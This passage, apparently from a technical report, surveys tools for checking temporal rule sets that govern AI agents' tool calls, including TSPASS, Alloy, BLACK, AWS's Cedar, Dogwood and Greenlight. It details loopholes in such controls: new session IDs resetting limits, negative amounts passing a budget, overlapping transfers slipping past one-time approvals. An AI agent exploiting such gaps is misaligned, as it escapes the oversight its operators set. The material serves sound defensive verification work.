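| Initial | ∀x fresh(x) | Nobody has closed a ticket before step 0. |
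| Initial | refund(t) ∨ due(t) | Ticket t gets its refund at step 0 or waits for it. |
| Universal | refund(x) → ¬fresh(x) | Rule 3 |
| Universal | close(x) → banned(x) | Rule 4, first half |
| Universal | banned(x) → ¬refund(x) | Rule 4, second half |
| Step | fresh(x) ∧ ¬close(x) → X fresh(x) | A ticket stays fresh until someone closes it. |
| Step | banned(x) → X banned(x) | A ban is permanent. |
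| Step | due(x) → X (due(x) ∨ refund(x)) | Only a refund ends the waiting. |
| Eventuality | F ¬due(x) | No ticket waits forever. |

All clauses outside the initial part hold for every ticket at every step. The strict normal form allows only one predicate on each side of a step clause, so two of these clauses would need additional predicate names. According to *Special flags for the "fotl-translate" tool*, the translator that comes with the prover TSPASS has an option that permits longer step clauses.

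The *step resolution rule* combines statements about the next step. No banned ticket gets a refund, so the last step clause yields due(x) → X (due(x) ∨ ¬banned(x)). Combining this with the permanence of bans gives

due(x) ∧ banned(x) → X due(x)

Rule 3 similarly leads to due(x) ∧ fresh(x) ∧ ¬close(x) → X due(x). If step resolution shows that a condition allows no next state, the prover adds the universal clause that this condition never holds.

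To apply the *eventuality resolution rule*, a prover searches for a loop, a condition that keeps itself true and prevents the required event. Here, a waiting ticket is in the loop if it is banned, or if it is fresh and nobody is closing it. A banned ticket stays banned. A fresh ticket that nobody closes is still fresh at the next step, where either somebody closes it, which bans it, or nobody does. In every case the ticket is still waiting, so it stays in the loop. Since no ticket may wait forever, the prover infers that no ticket is ever in the loop. But ticket t is fresh at step 0, so it gets no refund and must wait, which puts it in the loop whether or not somebody is closing it. Because of this contradiction, a prover should report "unsatisfiable".

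The clauses describe t as a ticket that exists at step 0. This matters because TeMP and TSPASS, the two provers described next, assume expanding domains, so new values may appear during a session. If the author had asked for F ∃x refund(x) instead, a ticket that is not fresh could appear at step 5, since the initial clause covers only the tickets of step 0. The agent could refund it without anyone having closed it, and the prover would report that refunds are possible.

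### TeMP and TSPASS

TeMP was the first automatic prover for monodic temporal logic. It uses Vampire, a prover for ordinary first-order logic, for most of the reasoning (Hustadt, Riazanov and colleagues, *TeMP*, 2004). TeMP gives each predicate an extra argument for time, so the rule that bans are permanent becomes, roughly, "if x is banned at time n, then x is banned at time s(n)", where s(n) is the time after n. Vampire derives everything it can by step resolution. TeMP then looks for a loop for each eventuality, adds what follows from any loop it finds, and starts again.

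If a rule says that every refund needs a signature, the prover replaces "there is a signer" with a function of the ticket. Functions can nest without limit, so Vampire may derive clauses forever, in which case TeMP may never reach the loop that completes the proof. Rules 3 and 4 avoid this problem because their clauses contain a single variable and no functions, so only finitely many clauses can follow from them.

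TSPASS avoids this kind of starvation by running its loop searches together. Ludwig and Hustadt explain in *TSPASS* that the solver marks each clause that belongs to a loop search, so one set of clauses can hold all the searches and step resolution can advance them. TSPASS is therefore guaranteed to find a contradiction eventually if there is one, but it may not halt on a satisfiable rule set.

To guarantee that it halts, the prover also has to restrict which clauses it combines. In *Deciding monodic fragments by temporal resolution*, Hustadt, Konev and Schmidt compare two calculi. In the first, every derivation is finite, but a single step may require solving an undecidable first-order problem. In the second, which TeMP implements, each step is easy, but a derivation may never end. They add an ordering of the predicates and a rule for selecting which of them to resolve on. With a suitable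 ordering and selection rule, resolution halts on the temporal versions of many classes for which it already halts without time.

To know whether a rule belongs to such a class, its author should check the rule's normal form, because the translation can introduce clauses that fall outside the class. For example, a first-order formula that begins ∃x ∀y ∀z ∃u belongs to a decidable class. If F is placed after the ∃x, the translation has to introduce a clause that begins ∀x ∀y ∀z ∃u, which belongs to an undecidable class.

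Published measurements for these provers are few. In 2004 there were no standard monodic problems and no rival prover, so the TeMP paper used random propositional formulas. TeMP was about ten times slower than TRP++, a propositional prover that applies the same rules, mainly because of the traffic between TeMP and Vampire. Ludwig and Hustadt later ran both monodic provers on 39 problems about a swarm of foraging robots, and published these five as representative:

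| Problem | Clauses, TeMP | Clauses, TSPASS | Time, TeMP | Time, TSPASS | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,611 | 5,707 | 0.481 s | 0.386 s | Satisfiable |
| 1 | 21,812 | 833 | 0.519 s | 0.075 s | Unsatisfiable |
| 2 | – | 4,827 | Over 12 min | 0.372 s | Unsatisfiable |
| 12 | 689 | 793 | 0.029 s | 0.073 s | Unsatisfiable |
| 18 | 32,395 | 5,262 | 0.975 s | 0.389 s | Unsatisfiable |

Problem 0 describes the robots, and each of the other problems tests a property of them. Each problem has at least seven eventualities, whereas the clauses for rules 3 and 4 have one. On an ordinary PC of the time, TSPASS solved all five in under half a second. This is encouraging for small rule sets, but the problems all come from one application, and the prover's developers chose them.

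The software is also old. The University of Liverpool's *TSPASS System* page offers version 0.94, with binaries compiled under Fedora 9, a Linux release from 2008. The change log in the *TSPASS* README lists one later version, which fixes a single bug. The newest paper the README cites is from 2010. An author can probably still compile the source code on Linux, but should not expect anyone to fix bugs in it.

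### Scaling up the simplest monodic class

Rule sets with only one-place predicates are among the simplest in monodic logic, but even they become a problem in larger applications. *Efficient First-Order Temporal Logic for Infinite-State Systems* draws this conclusion from earlier work with TeMP, much of it on what agents know. For example, in *First-Order Temporal Verification in Practice* (2005), Fernández-Gago, Hustadt, Dixon and colleagues translated temporal logics of knowledge into monodic logic so that a monodic prover could check them.

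The proposed answer is FOTLX, the restricted logic whose "exactly one of these predicates" conditions were discussed earlier in connection with equality. If the sets of mutually exclusive predicates have sizes N₁, …, Nₙ and there are Nₐ other predicates, checking satisfiability takes time 2 to the power O(N₁ · … · Nₙ · 2^Nₐ). Each additional predicate outside the sets doubles the exponent.

This is awkward for rules about earlier calls, because translating them to the normal form creates independent predicates. If each ticket is in one of four exclusive states, there are four combinations. Adding *fresh*, *banned* and *due* as independent predicates raises this to 4 · 2³ = 32. According to the paper, few additions are likely in practice, since descriptions of state machines are nearly in the normal form already. A rule author can therefore write rules about a ticket's current state, for example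 "refund only tickets in the state *closed*", instead of its history.

### Alloy 6

Alloy is a language for describing systems as sets and relations. Its analyser searches for examples and counterexamples with a limited number of objects. Alloy 6, released in 2021, adds sets that change over time and temporal operators for the future and the past, which an extension called Electrum had introduced earlier. Rules 3 and 4 and the goal take a few lines:

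```
sig Ticket {}
var sig Close, Refund in Ticket {}

fact rule3 { always all x: Refund | before once (x in Close) }
fact rule4 { always all x: Close | always (x not in Refund) }

run refundPossible { eventually some Refund } for 1 but 1.. steps
```

The second line declares the tickets that the agent closes and refunds at each step. Alloy's "once" includes the present step and "before" moves back one step, so "before once" means P. The last line searches for a session with a refund and at most one ticket. Alloy should find no instance. Alloy's traces are infinite, but this doesn't affect the answer, because a trace can continue with empty steps forever after the agent finishes its work.

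Alloy limits the number of steps separately. By default, it considers traces with up to ten different steps that then loop back to one of them, and it checks these with a SAT solver, a program for propositional formulas without time. The setting "1.. steps" removes the limit. Alloy then calls an external model checker, NuSMV or nuXmv, which covers sessions of every length.

Alloy always needs a limit on the number of tickets, so people usually treat it as a tool for finding bugs. Any session it finds is real, but a search limited to three tickets could miss a session that needs four. For rules in a small-domain fragment, the search is a proof once the limit reaches the computed bound. Rules 3 and 4 are universal and name no tickets, and the goal has one witness, so the bound is one ticket. With unlimited steps, a result of "no instance" for one ticket proves that no agent with any number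 of tickets can ever issue a refund.

With ten steps, the result would still be a proof here, but for a different reason. A single ticket has seven possible types under these rules, and a shortest session never repeats a type. A shortest session with a refund would therefore have at most seven steps, plus one empty step that repeats. For larger rule sets, this bound soon grows too large to be useful, and the complete analysis is the better choice.

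A limit below the bound can give a wrong diagnosis. Rule 5 requires two people for a payment. With a limit of one person, Alloy would find no session with a payment, and an author who took this as proof that no payment is possible would start repairing a rule set that works. Alloy lets an author set a separate limit for each type, and the test on argument types gave a bound of two people and one invoice.

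### Propositional solvers

An author can also ground the rules and give them to a solver for propositional linear temporal logic (LTL). For one ticket, the input is

G (refund → P close) ∧ G (close → G ¬refund) ∧ F refund

Again the expected answer is "unsatisfiable". Tahrat, Braun and colleagues (2020) tried to use several off-the-shelf LTL solvers in *Automated Reasoning in Temporal DL-Lite* and found that many lack past operators. A formula with past operators always has an equivalent without them, but the known translations can make it exponentially longer or worse. A translation that only has to preserve satisfiability lengthens the formula by a constant factor. For rule 3, it is enough to replace P close with a new proposition c and add ¬c ∧ G (X c ↔ c ∨ close), which makes c true exactly when a closing has occurred earlier.

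Tahrat and colleagues also show that grounding can work for some rules outside the universal class. Their temporal description logic describes classes of objects that change over time. It can require each object to have a certain number of partners in a relation, which involves a "there is". The translation adds one constant for each direction of each relation to stand for the required partners, and a proposition that records whether the relation ever applies to anything. It then replaces each "for every" statement with one copy for each constant. Satisfiability in this language is PSPACE-complete, as it is for propositional rules.

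The language permits relations that never change, which make many other temporal logics undecidable. For example, it can state that every person has exactly one name for the whole timeline, so data that give the same person the name Kennedy at one time and Marc at another produce a contradiction. The language stays manageable because it can count the objects related to a given object but can't pick out those with a given property. It can therefore express "Every account has exactly one owner" but not "Refund an account only if its owner has passed verification."

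Solvers for finite traces match agent sessions more closely. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2018) presents one called CDLSC, which treats satisfiability as a search for a path. Each state represents what the rest of the session still has to achieve, and a SAT solver computes possible next states only when the search needs them. CDLSC learns from both successful and failed attempts. When the SAT solver finds a combination of obligations impossible, CDLSC can use that result to rule out other states. In the paper's experiments, CDLSC was about four times as fast as the second-best solver, but the experiments used test formulas and don't show how long a set of grounded agent rules would take.

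The small-domain bound also gives the solver a smaller problem. Rule 2 over two stocks and two numbers needs eight propositions, four for sales and four for approvals. With ten stocks and ten numbers, it would need 200.

### BLACK and rules with numbers

For rules with amounts, Geatti and colleagues implemented their 2022 procedure for temporal logic modulo theories in BLACK, which began as a solver for propositional temporal logic. For each length k in turn, BLACK gives an SMT solver one formula that covers every way a session could unfold. It stops when one of these possible sessions meets every requirement or when all of them contain a contradiction.

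BLACK doesn't accept rules 3 and 4 in their quantified form, because it doesn't allow temporal operators inside quantifiers. It can check the grounded version for one ticket. That version contains no data, so BLACK can use the original propositional method, which can also detect when extending a branch is pointless.

Rule 6 shows where the method for data may run forever. Suppose a shop's charges never exceed 40 and another team has decided that refunds below 50 aren't worth processing. For a single charge c and a current refund r, the rules and the goal are

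c ≤ 40 ∧ G (○c = c) ∧ G (refund → r ≤ c) ∧ G (refund → r ≥ 50) ∧ F refund

No refund can satisfy both limits, so refunds are a dead action. A search that only increases k never finishes, as with the buyer and seller whose prices never meet. The 2023 test for abandoning hopeless attempts stops the search, because after every step the history constraint is c ≤ 40 and the remaining task is still a refund. Without the minimum of 50, the first attempt succeeds with a charge and a refund of 40.

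In general, the 2022 procedure is sure to halt only if the underlying theory is decidable and either a tool is usable or a guarantee fails. Geatti and colleagues tested BLACK on new benchmarks over several theories and report that it solved satisfiable instances and some unsatisfiable ones.

BLACK's language can also describe the system around the agent. In one example, a company's hiring process reads from a database, and functions look up the columns of a table just as amount(x) looked up the amount of a charge. Given a formula I for the initial state, a formula T for the permitted transitions and a property ψ, BLACK tests I ∧ G T ∧ ψ for satisfiability. If ψ negates a guarantee such as "every open position is eventually closed", any session BLACK finds violates that guarantee.

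### Finding the rules that conflict

The tools differ in how much diagnostic information they provide. An author who learns that refunds are impossible wants to know which rules are responsible, and one who learns that a guarantee fails wants to see a session that violates it.

| Tool | If a session exists | If none exists |
|---|---|---|
| TSPASS, quantified rules | Reports "satisfiable" but constructs no session | Reports "unsatisfiable"; its list of options has none for a conflicting subset |
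| TSPASS, propositional rules | Can construct a session | The same |
| Alloy 6 | Displays the session step by step | Can highlight conflicting lines only with a SAT solver that records its proofs, not with the external model checkers |
| BLACK | Gives the values at every step | Can extract a conflicting core from propositional rules |

There are also specialised methods for propositional rules, and the MaRDI portal's *TRP++* entry lists several papers on them. One of these, *Extracting unsatisfiable cores for LTL via temporal resolution*, describes how to record which clauses the prover used to derive the contradiction and trace them back to the original formula.

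If a tool provides no conflicting subset, a rule author can find one by deletion. Starting with a rule set that makes the goal impossible, the author removes one rule at a time and checks again after each removal. The author leaves the rule out for good if the goal is still impossible and puts it back if the goal has become possible. After one pass, the remaining rules form a minimal conflict, meaning that removing any one of them makes the goal possible. For the 25 temporal policies that AWS allows per engine, this takes at most 25 further checks.

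Suppose the rule set consists of rules 1, 3 and 4. Refunds are still impossible without rule 1, so rule 1 isn't part of the conflict. The session {refund(t)} is possible without rule 3, and the session {close(t)} {refund(t)} is possible without rule 4. The conflict therefore consists of rules 3 and 4, and the author can see from the two sessions what each rule prevents. If a check doesn't finish in time, the author can put the removed rule back and continue. The final set still makes refunds impossible, but it may contain a rule that isn't part of the conflict.

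## Cedar, Dogwood and Greenlight: analysis in a deployed policy language

To use Alloy, TSPASS or BLACK, an author has to translate the rules into the tool's own notation, and may make mistakes in doing so. The translation is unnecessary if a program can analyse the language that the policy engine enforces. AWS designed its policy language Cedar to allow such analysis, and cites Cedar's suitability for automated reasoning as a reason for using it in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, the language behind rules 1 and 2, which extends Cedar with conditions on a session's history. Cedar's analysis is unavailable for policy sets with such conditions, although most of the documented examples belong to decidable fragments.

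### How a solver analyses Cedar policies

A Cedar policy permits or forbids requests. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource, and includes a context record with further data, such as the arguments of a tool call. The engine allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. The decision does not depend on the session's history, so the same request always gets the same decision.

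Suppose an old policy set A permits refunds up to 100. A new set B permits refunds up to 500 but forbids trainees to issue any. Let a be the amount, and let t be true if the principal is a trainee:

- allow_A: a ≤ 100
- allow_B: a ≤ 500 ∧ ¬t

To find out whether B grants new permissions, a program uses an SMT solver to check whether allow_B ∧ ¬allow_A is satisfiable. It is, for example with a = 101 and t false. B also takes permissions away if allow_A ∧ ¬allow_B is satisfiable. One solution is a = 50 with t true, which is a small refund by a trainee.

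The general translation works the same way. A schema fixes the type of every field, so a request becomes a fixed list of typed variables. Attributes of users and resources become functions. Cedar has no loops or recursion, so each condition becomes one finite formula. Cedar ignores a policy whose condition causes an error, for instance when a sum exceeds the largest 64-bit number, so the formula also has to represent errors. A translation that left them out would miss requests that are allowed only because a forbid policy caused an error and was ignored.

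The main difficulty in the translation is group membership. If a trainee belongs to a team and the team belongs to a department, the trainee must also belong to the department. Stating this rule for all users and groups requires a "for every" quantifier, which solvers can't handle reliably. Cedar's translation therefore states it only for the finitely many users and groups that expressions in the policies can refer to. This is enough because, as in the small-domain argument, values that no policy can refer to don't affect the decision.

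The translation is sound and complete, so if the solver finds no solution, no request of the kind in question exists, and any solution it finds describes a request that could occur. Imperial College London's *Cedar*, the abstract of a talk by the Amazon scientist Mike Hicks, explains that Cedar's developers model the engine in Dafny, a programming language that supports proofs, and run millions of automated tests that compare the model with the implementation. SymCert, a framework from 2026, adds proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Such proofs matter for analysis because an error in the translation would make the solver correctly solve a different problem from the one intended. The proofs can't show that the schema describes the tools correctly.

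AWS lists the questions that its Cedar Analysis toolkit can answer. Each of them comes down to satisfiability:

| Question | Formula for the solver |
|---|---|
| Are A and B equivalent? | allow_A and allow_B differ; no solution means "yes" |
| Does B grant new permissions? | allow_B ∧ ¬allow_A |
| Does B break existing access? | allow_A ∧ ¬allow_B |
| Is policy p ineffective? | The decisions with and without p differ; no solution means "yes" |
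| Does B deny everything? | allow_B; no solution means "yes" |

### Conditions on the history of a session

In Dogwood, rule 3 looks like this, with shortened names:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h Action::"close"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.ticket: context.input.ticket
    }
};
```

The condition holds if the session's record contains a successful call to `close` from the last 24 hours with the same ticket as the current refund request. The `eventResource` line requires both calls to go to the same resource, here a gateway the agent uses to reach its tools.

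InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* describes Dogwood's operators as abbreviations in a core subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which adds time windows to FO-LTL. They include "formerly" and operators that count events, count distinct values, or sum amounts within a window. AWS also documents a windowed "since". When a request arrives, the interpreter evaluates each temporal condition on the recorded events and stores the result in a field of Cedar's context record. Cedar then decides as usual. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

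InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, and that AWS gives this as its reason for building a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Temporal conditions are harder to analyze because a session can have any length, so the fixed list of variables that describes a single request can't describe every possible history.

Before enforcement, AWS lets policy authors test a temporal policy in log-only mode, where the engine records what the policy would decide without blocking anything. The trial shows the policy's effect only on sessions that occur while it runs, so an author can miss a conflict that requires an unusual order of calls.

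Some rules also change meaning in Dogwood, because every temporal condition needs a window and AWS limits windows to 24 hours. An author who writes rule 4 as "forbid a refund if the ticket was closed within the last 24 hours" gets a ban that lapses after a day if the session is still open. This makes no difference with rule 3 as written above, because the permit expires at the same moment as the ban. But if another policy permits refunds of any ticket with a manager's approval, the agent can refund a closed ticket the next day.

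Guarantees apply only within a single session. AWS warns that the caller chooses the session ID, so a caller can reset a limit on the number of calls by starting a new session. A proof that no session contains more than three transfers in five minutes does not rule out a higher total across two concurrent sessions.

### Permit, forbid and deny by default as one formula

Let t be a tool with arguments x̄, and let t(x̄) stand for an authorised request. If α₁, …, αⱼ are the conditions of all permits for the tool and β₁, …, βₖ those of all forbids, the engine enforces

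∀x̄ G (t(x̄) → (α₁ ∨ … ∨ αⱼ) ∧ ¬β₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬βₖ)

If the tool has no permit, the disjunction is empty and therefore false, so no request for the tool can succeed. This is the deny-by-default rule. The rule set R is the conjunction of these formulas for all tools. A satisfiability test needs R and facts about the environment, such as that every response follows a request.

Two details of the translation affect the answers. Dogwood's "formerly" includes the present event and P does not, so "formerly φ" becomes φ ∨ P φ. When φ describes a response, P φ is enough, because the engine evaluates policies when a request arrives, before any response to it exists. If a policy matches error events, R also needs an event for attempted calls, because a denied attempt leaves an error in the record.

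In the formula, forbids accumulate, but one permit is enough, so a broad permit removes the effect of every narrower one. In the earlier example with circular prerequisites, an author who copies only AWS's two conditional permits makes both transfers and lookups unusable. An author who also copies the two unconditional permits, one for each tool, lets the agent transfer money to any account without looking it up.

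For the same reason, an author who wants two conditions to apply together needs to put both in a single permit rather than two, or write one as a permit and the other as a forbid with its condition negated.

### Where the documented patterns belong

The required line about the gateway could put almost every pattern outside the monodic fragment. If a policy applies to all gateways, rule 1 has to carry both an account and a gateway from the lookup to the transfer, so its temporal subformula has two free variables. AWS's examples nearly always avoid this by naming one particular gateway, which acts as a constant. An author whose policy covers several gateways can write one copy of the rule for each.

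The table is written for a single gateway and omits fields that no rule mentions. "Transfer", "lookup" and "history" stand for authorised requests, and "transferred", "lookedUp" and "historyRead" for successful responses. Each formula holds at every step.

| Pattern | Formula | Monodic | Universal | Counting | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-input integrity | ∀x (transfer(x) → P≤1h lookedUp(x)) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
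| Approval of the same stock and number | ∀s ∀n (sell(s, n) → P≤1h approved(s, n)) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tool sequencing | lookup → P≤5m transfer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One-time approval | transfer → ¬transferred S≤1h lookedUp | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cool-down | transfer → ¬P≤1m transferred | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual exclusion | (history → ¬P≤2m transfer) ∧ (transfer → ¬P≤2m history) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
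| Multi-hop chain | (history → P≤5m lookedUp) ∧ (transfer → P≤5m historyRead) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rate limit | At most three transfers in five minutes | After rewriting | After rewriting | Yes | No |
| Budget | Transfers in five minutes total less than 3,000 | No | No | No | Yes |

Five of the nine patterns need no variables once the unused fields are removed. They are formulas of propositional temporal logic with windows, which a program can check even with real-valued time. AWS documents two more patterns that fit existing rows. A rule on data freshness, which requires a recent successful call, has the same form as tool sequencing. A "continuous precondition", where a later event can cancel a confirmation, has the same form as the one-time approval.

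The rate limit needs counting, but a fixed limit can be rewritten. Nesting P three times, as for the limit on refunds per customer, isn't enough here, because all the earlier transfers must lie within the same five minutes. Instead, an author can label the transfers in turn 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any transfer and the third one after it then have the same label. The limit holds exactly when two transfers with the same label are never within five minutes of each other:

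transferᵢ → ¬P≤5m transferᵢ, for i = 1, 2, 3

Another formula for each label fixes the order, for example by requiring that the transfer before a transfer₂ was a transfer₁. The labels exist only in the analysis, and every session has exactly one correct labelling, so the rewriting doesn't change which sessions are possible.

A limit on the number of different values doesn't need labels. "At most three different recipients in an hour" means that whenever the agent transfers money to x₄, no three distinct accounts other than x₄ received transfers in the last hour. The rule is universal, and the small-domain argument covers it. Every P in it has only one free variable, but the quasimodel method can't check the rule because it needs equality to require that the accounts differ.

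Budgets are the real exception. If every amount is a positive whole number, a total below 3,000 allows at most 2,999 transfers in five minutes, so an analysis could in principle label them as well. But AWS's example declares the amount only as an integer. If nothing else rejects negative amounts, the agent can request a transfer of −5,000 and then one of 7,000, and the engine authorises both because the total is 2,000. The second request would pass even if the transfer tool refused the first, because the sum counts authorised requests, not completed transfers. An analyser that handles sums should report that this session violates the guarantee "no single transfer reaches 3,000".

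### Faults that an analyser should find

The simplest case is the cool-down that matches requests and therefore forbids every transfer. As a formula, it is

transfer → ¬(transfer ∨ P≤1m transfer)

The contradiction lies within one step, so a solver can find it without reasoning about time.

The one-time approval has a less obvious fault. It is supposed to let each approval cover one transfer, and it blocks a further transfer once an earlier one has *completed*. The author's guarantee is that no two transfers complete after the same approval:

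G (transferred → ¬transferred S lookedUp)

The following session obeys the policy and breaks the guarantee:

{lookedUp} {transfer} {transfer} {transferred} {transferred}

When the agent requests the second transfer, the first is still running, so the record contains no completed transfer since the approval and the engine authorises both. If the rule matched requests instead of completed transfers, it would have the same fault as the cool-down, because the present request would count as a transfer since the approval and block itself. The guarantee holds if the agent always waits for one transfer to finish before requesting another. An author can add this as an assumption about the environment, but something other than the policy then has to make it true.

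InfoQ describes a related fault, taken from AWS's announcement, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any of them completes. A policy with a $5,000 cap allows all three if it adds up responses, but denies the third if it adds up requests. An analyser can find both faults only if its model lets one call start before another completes.

Combining two documented patterns can also block a tool. Under the multi-hop chain, a transfer requires a completed history call within the last five minutes. Mutual exclusion forbids a transfer if the agent requested the history within the last two. With both in force, the agent can still transfer money, but it has to wait for two minutes after requesting the history. Suppose the author now shortens the chain's window from five minutes to one. A transfer then needs

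- a history response at most one minute ago, and
- no history request in the last two minutes.

Every response follows a request, so the history call must have taken more than a minute. An analyser with no information about response times reports that transfers are possible and gives a session with a slow history tool. If the author specifies that the tool always responds within a minute, the analyser reports that transfers are a dead action. The counterexample is useful in either case, because few authors would expect transfers to work only when another tool is slow.

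### A partial analysis with Cedar's own tools

Dogwood's interpreter stores the result of each temporal condition in a Cedar context field, which suggests a partial remedy. An author can write the policies in plain Cedar with these fields and have Cedar Analysis treat each field as an unknown Boolean. The analysis then covers every possible history, as well as combinations of values that no history can produce.

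If Cedar Analysis finds no request that the new policies allow and the old ones deny, then no such request exists after any history. The analysis would also detect the four permits that cancel each other. The condition for transfers is b ∨ true, where b stands for "an earlier lookup returned this account". This is true whatever b is, so the temporal permit has no effect.

A positive answer may be wrong. In the faulty cool-down, the field "there is a transfer request within the last minute" is true whenever the engine evaluates a transfer. Cedar Analysis doesn't account for this, so it reports that transfers are possible when the field is false. An author can exclude some impossible combinations of field values by hand. For example, suppose a permit for refunds requires that the agent closed the ticket within the last hour, and a forbid applies if the agent closed it within the last 24 hours.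 If the author adds the condition that the hourly field implies the daily one, the analysis finds that refunds are a dead action.

Comparing two versions of a policy set one request at a time can also miss changes in what an agent can do over a session. Suppose the old version permits money transfers only after a lookup but contains no permit for lookups, so transfers never happen. The new version adds a permit for lookups, so the agent can now perform a lookup and then transfer money. Comparing single requests shows the change for lookups but none for transfers, because the condition on transfers is the same in both versions. Detecting the change for transfers requires a search over sessions, with one query for each tool under each version.

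Anyone who builds such a search can test its results against Dogwood. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* announced an open specification and a reference implementation, and InfoQ reports that AWS intends the implementation for testing the language, not for production. If an analyser produces a session as a counterexample, a developer can replay it in the reference implementation to check whether the engine authorises every call.

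### How much the quotas help

AWS allows 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy, so an engine has at most 75 temporal operators. Every documented window ends at the present, as in "within the last hour". For "formerly", only the latest matching event matters, because if it lies outside the window, all older ones do too. The same is true of "since", because if a condition has held since some earlier event, it has also held since the latest one. One timer per operator is therefore enough for patterns without variables, sums or counting.

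The service records time in nanoseconds, and 24 hours is 86.4 trillion nanoseconds. A timer that counts up to 24 hours needs 47 bits, so 75 timers need 3,525. No program could check every combination of their values one by one, but an SMT solver can treat each timer as a single number, and a timed automaton can treat it as a clock.

The quotas help less with the other patterns. A rate limit counts as one policy whether it allows three calls or three thousand, but its rewritten form has a label and a timer for each permitted call. Rules with variables need separate timers for each combination of values in the small domain. The chain from quotes to approvals and sales is still easy to check because its domain has only one stock and one number. Policies without temporal conditions don't count towards the limit of 25, but they can make the rest of the formula much larger.

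Limiting rule sets to 25 policies doesn't by itself make them decidable. The proofs in the earlier sections use roughly one rule per program instruction, so their rule sets would soon exceed the limit, but a single program that can run all others might still fit if its input were stored in constants. The documented patterns, like rules 1 to 6, provide more important protection because they never require a future call and so can't trap a session that has complied so far.

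This may change. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood about what must eventually happen. Combined with the existing bans, such rules could create traps like the one with the double charge, and an author would then need to analyze all reachable histories.

### What AWS says about Greenlight

*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 1 December 2026) reported on Greenlight, a new AWS service in preview that brings automated reasoning back to agent rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts policies from material such as company procedures, security standards and records of tool calls. Greenlight then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded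 calls it would block. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) adds that Greenlight looks for combinations of access that would allow an unintended action.

Testing a proposed policy on recorded calls is easy because it only requires evaluating the policy on finite traces, which the policy engine does anyway. Detecting conflicts and unintended combinations in advance is harder, and how hard depends on what the rules may refer to. If they concern only which tools and network addresses an agent can reach, Cedar's methods are sufficient. Greenlight needs one of the decidable fragments or a bounded search if the rules concern the order of calls and the arguments that calls share.

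AWS executives describe Greenlight's results differently. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS chief executive Matt Garman as saying that the logic proves an agent has no way to break a specified rule. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, the vice president responsible for AWS's AI services, makes a narrower claim. Greenlight returns a counterexample if it finds a path that breaks a rule. If it finds none among the paths it explored, Bice calls the result a mathematical proof, but only for the policies and system the customer has specified and modelled. UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* likewise reports that the service is meant to cover all combinations of actions within a specified model.

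Bice's version is more credible, because a language model helps turn written procedures into rules, and a proof about a rule can't show that the rule means what its author intended. His claim also depends on which paths Greenlight explores. The absence of a counterexample is a proof if the model being checked has finitely many states and Greenlight visits all of them. If it explores only sessions up to a certain length, a longer session may still break the rule.

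The launch reports do not name the logic that Greenlight uses, state a limit on the number of calls or data values, or say whether the analysis covers conditions on session history. Greenlight can deploy policies to AgentCore and to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that AWS describes as powered by Dogwood. Both can therefore enforce history conditions, but this does not show that Greenlight can analyze them, because Dogwood could already enforce them when it had no analysis.

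A customer can learn more by giving Greenlight rule sets for which the correct answer is known:

| Rule set and question | Correct answer | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cool-down that matches requests: can the agent transfer money? | No | The model leaves out the present event |
| One-time approval: can two transfers complete after one approval? | Yes, if they overlap | The model finishes each call before the next |
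| 25 links, each tool requiring the one before: can the agent use the last tool? | Yes, in the 26th call | The search covers only shorter sessions |
| Rule 5: can anybody pay an invoice? | Yes, with two people | The search includes only one person |

One of Bice's own examples shows how much can depend on the form of a rule. He uses "Never leave a passenger stranded" as an example of a rule for an airline's booking agent. Read literally, it requires a future call. Whenever the agent cancels passenger p's flight, it must eventually book another:

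∀p G (cancel(p) → F book(p))

An engine that only allows or denies calls can't enforce this. The airline could instead let the agent cancel a flight only after it has reserved a replacement:

∀p G (cancel(p) → P reserve(p))

This rule has the same form as rule 1. It is monodic and universal. A policy engine can enforce it, and a program can check in advance whether it conflicts with the airline's other rules.

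The size of real rule sets may also be a problem. Help Net Security reports that LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-auditing technology, wants to check its agents against thousands of lender policies. With a limit of 25 temporal policies per engine, nearly all of the lender policies would have to be rules about single requests, or the company would have to divide them among many engines and check each engine's rules separately.

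## Agent rule languages from research and what they check in advance

Research papers on agent rule languages name the logic they use, unlike the launch reports on Greenlight, so an outsider can work out what their checkers establish. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which translates rules into first-order logic and runs an SMT solver while the model is still writing a call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language of the same name, derived from FO-LTL, that can be used to score finished sessions or block calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines temporal formulas about tools with SMT constraints on the tools' arguments. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses an SMT solver without temporal logic. *Formal Policy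 Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses Datalog, a rule language from database research, to write policies. Its system, FORGE, appears in other papers under its earlier name, PCAS.

### One rule in five languages

The table adapts rule 3, "Refund ticket x only after closing x", to the style of each paper.

| System | Rule 3 | Where the quantifiers stand |
|---|---|---|
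| Agent-C | `Before(refund(ticket = x), True, close(ticket = y), x == y)` | "For every step", then "there is an earlier step" |
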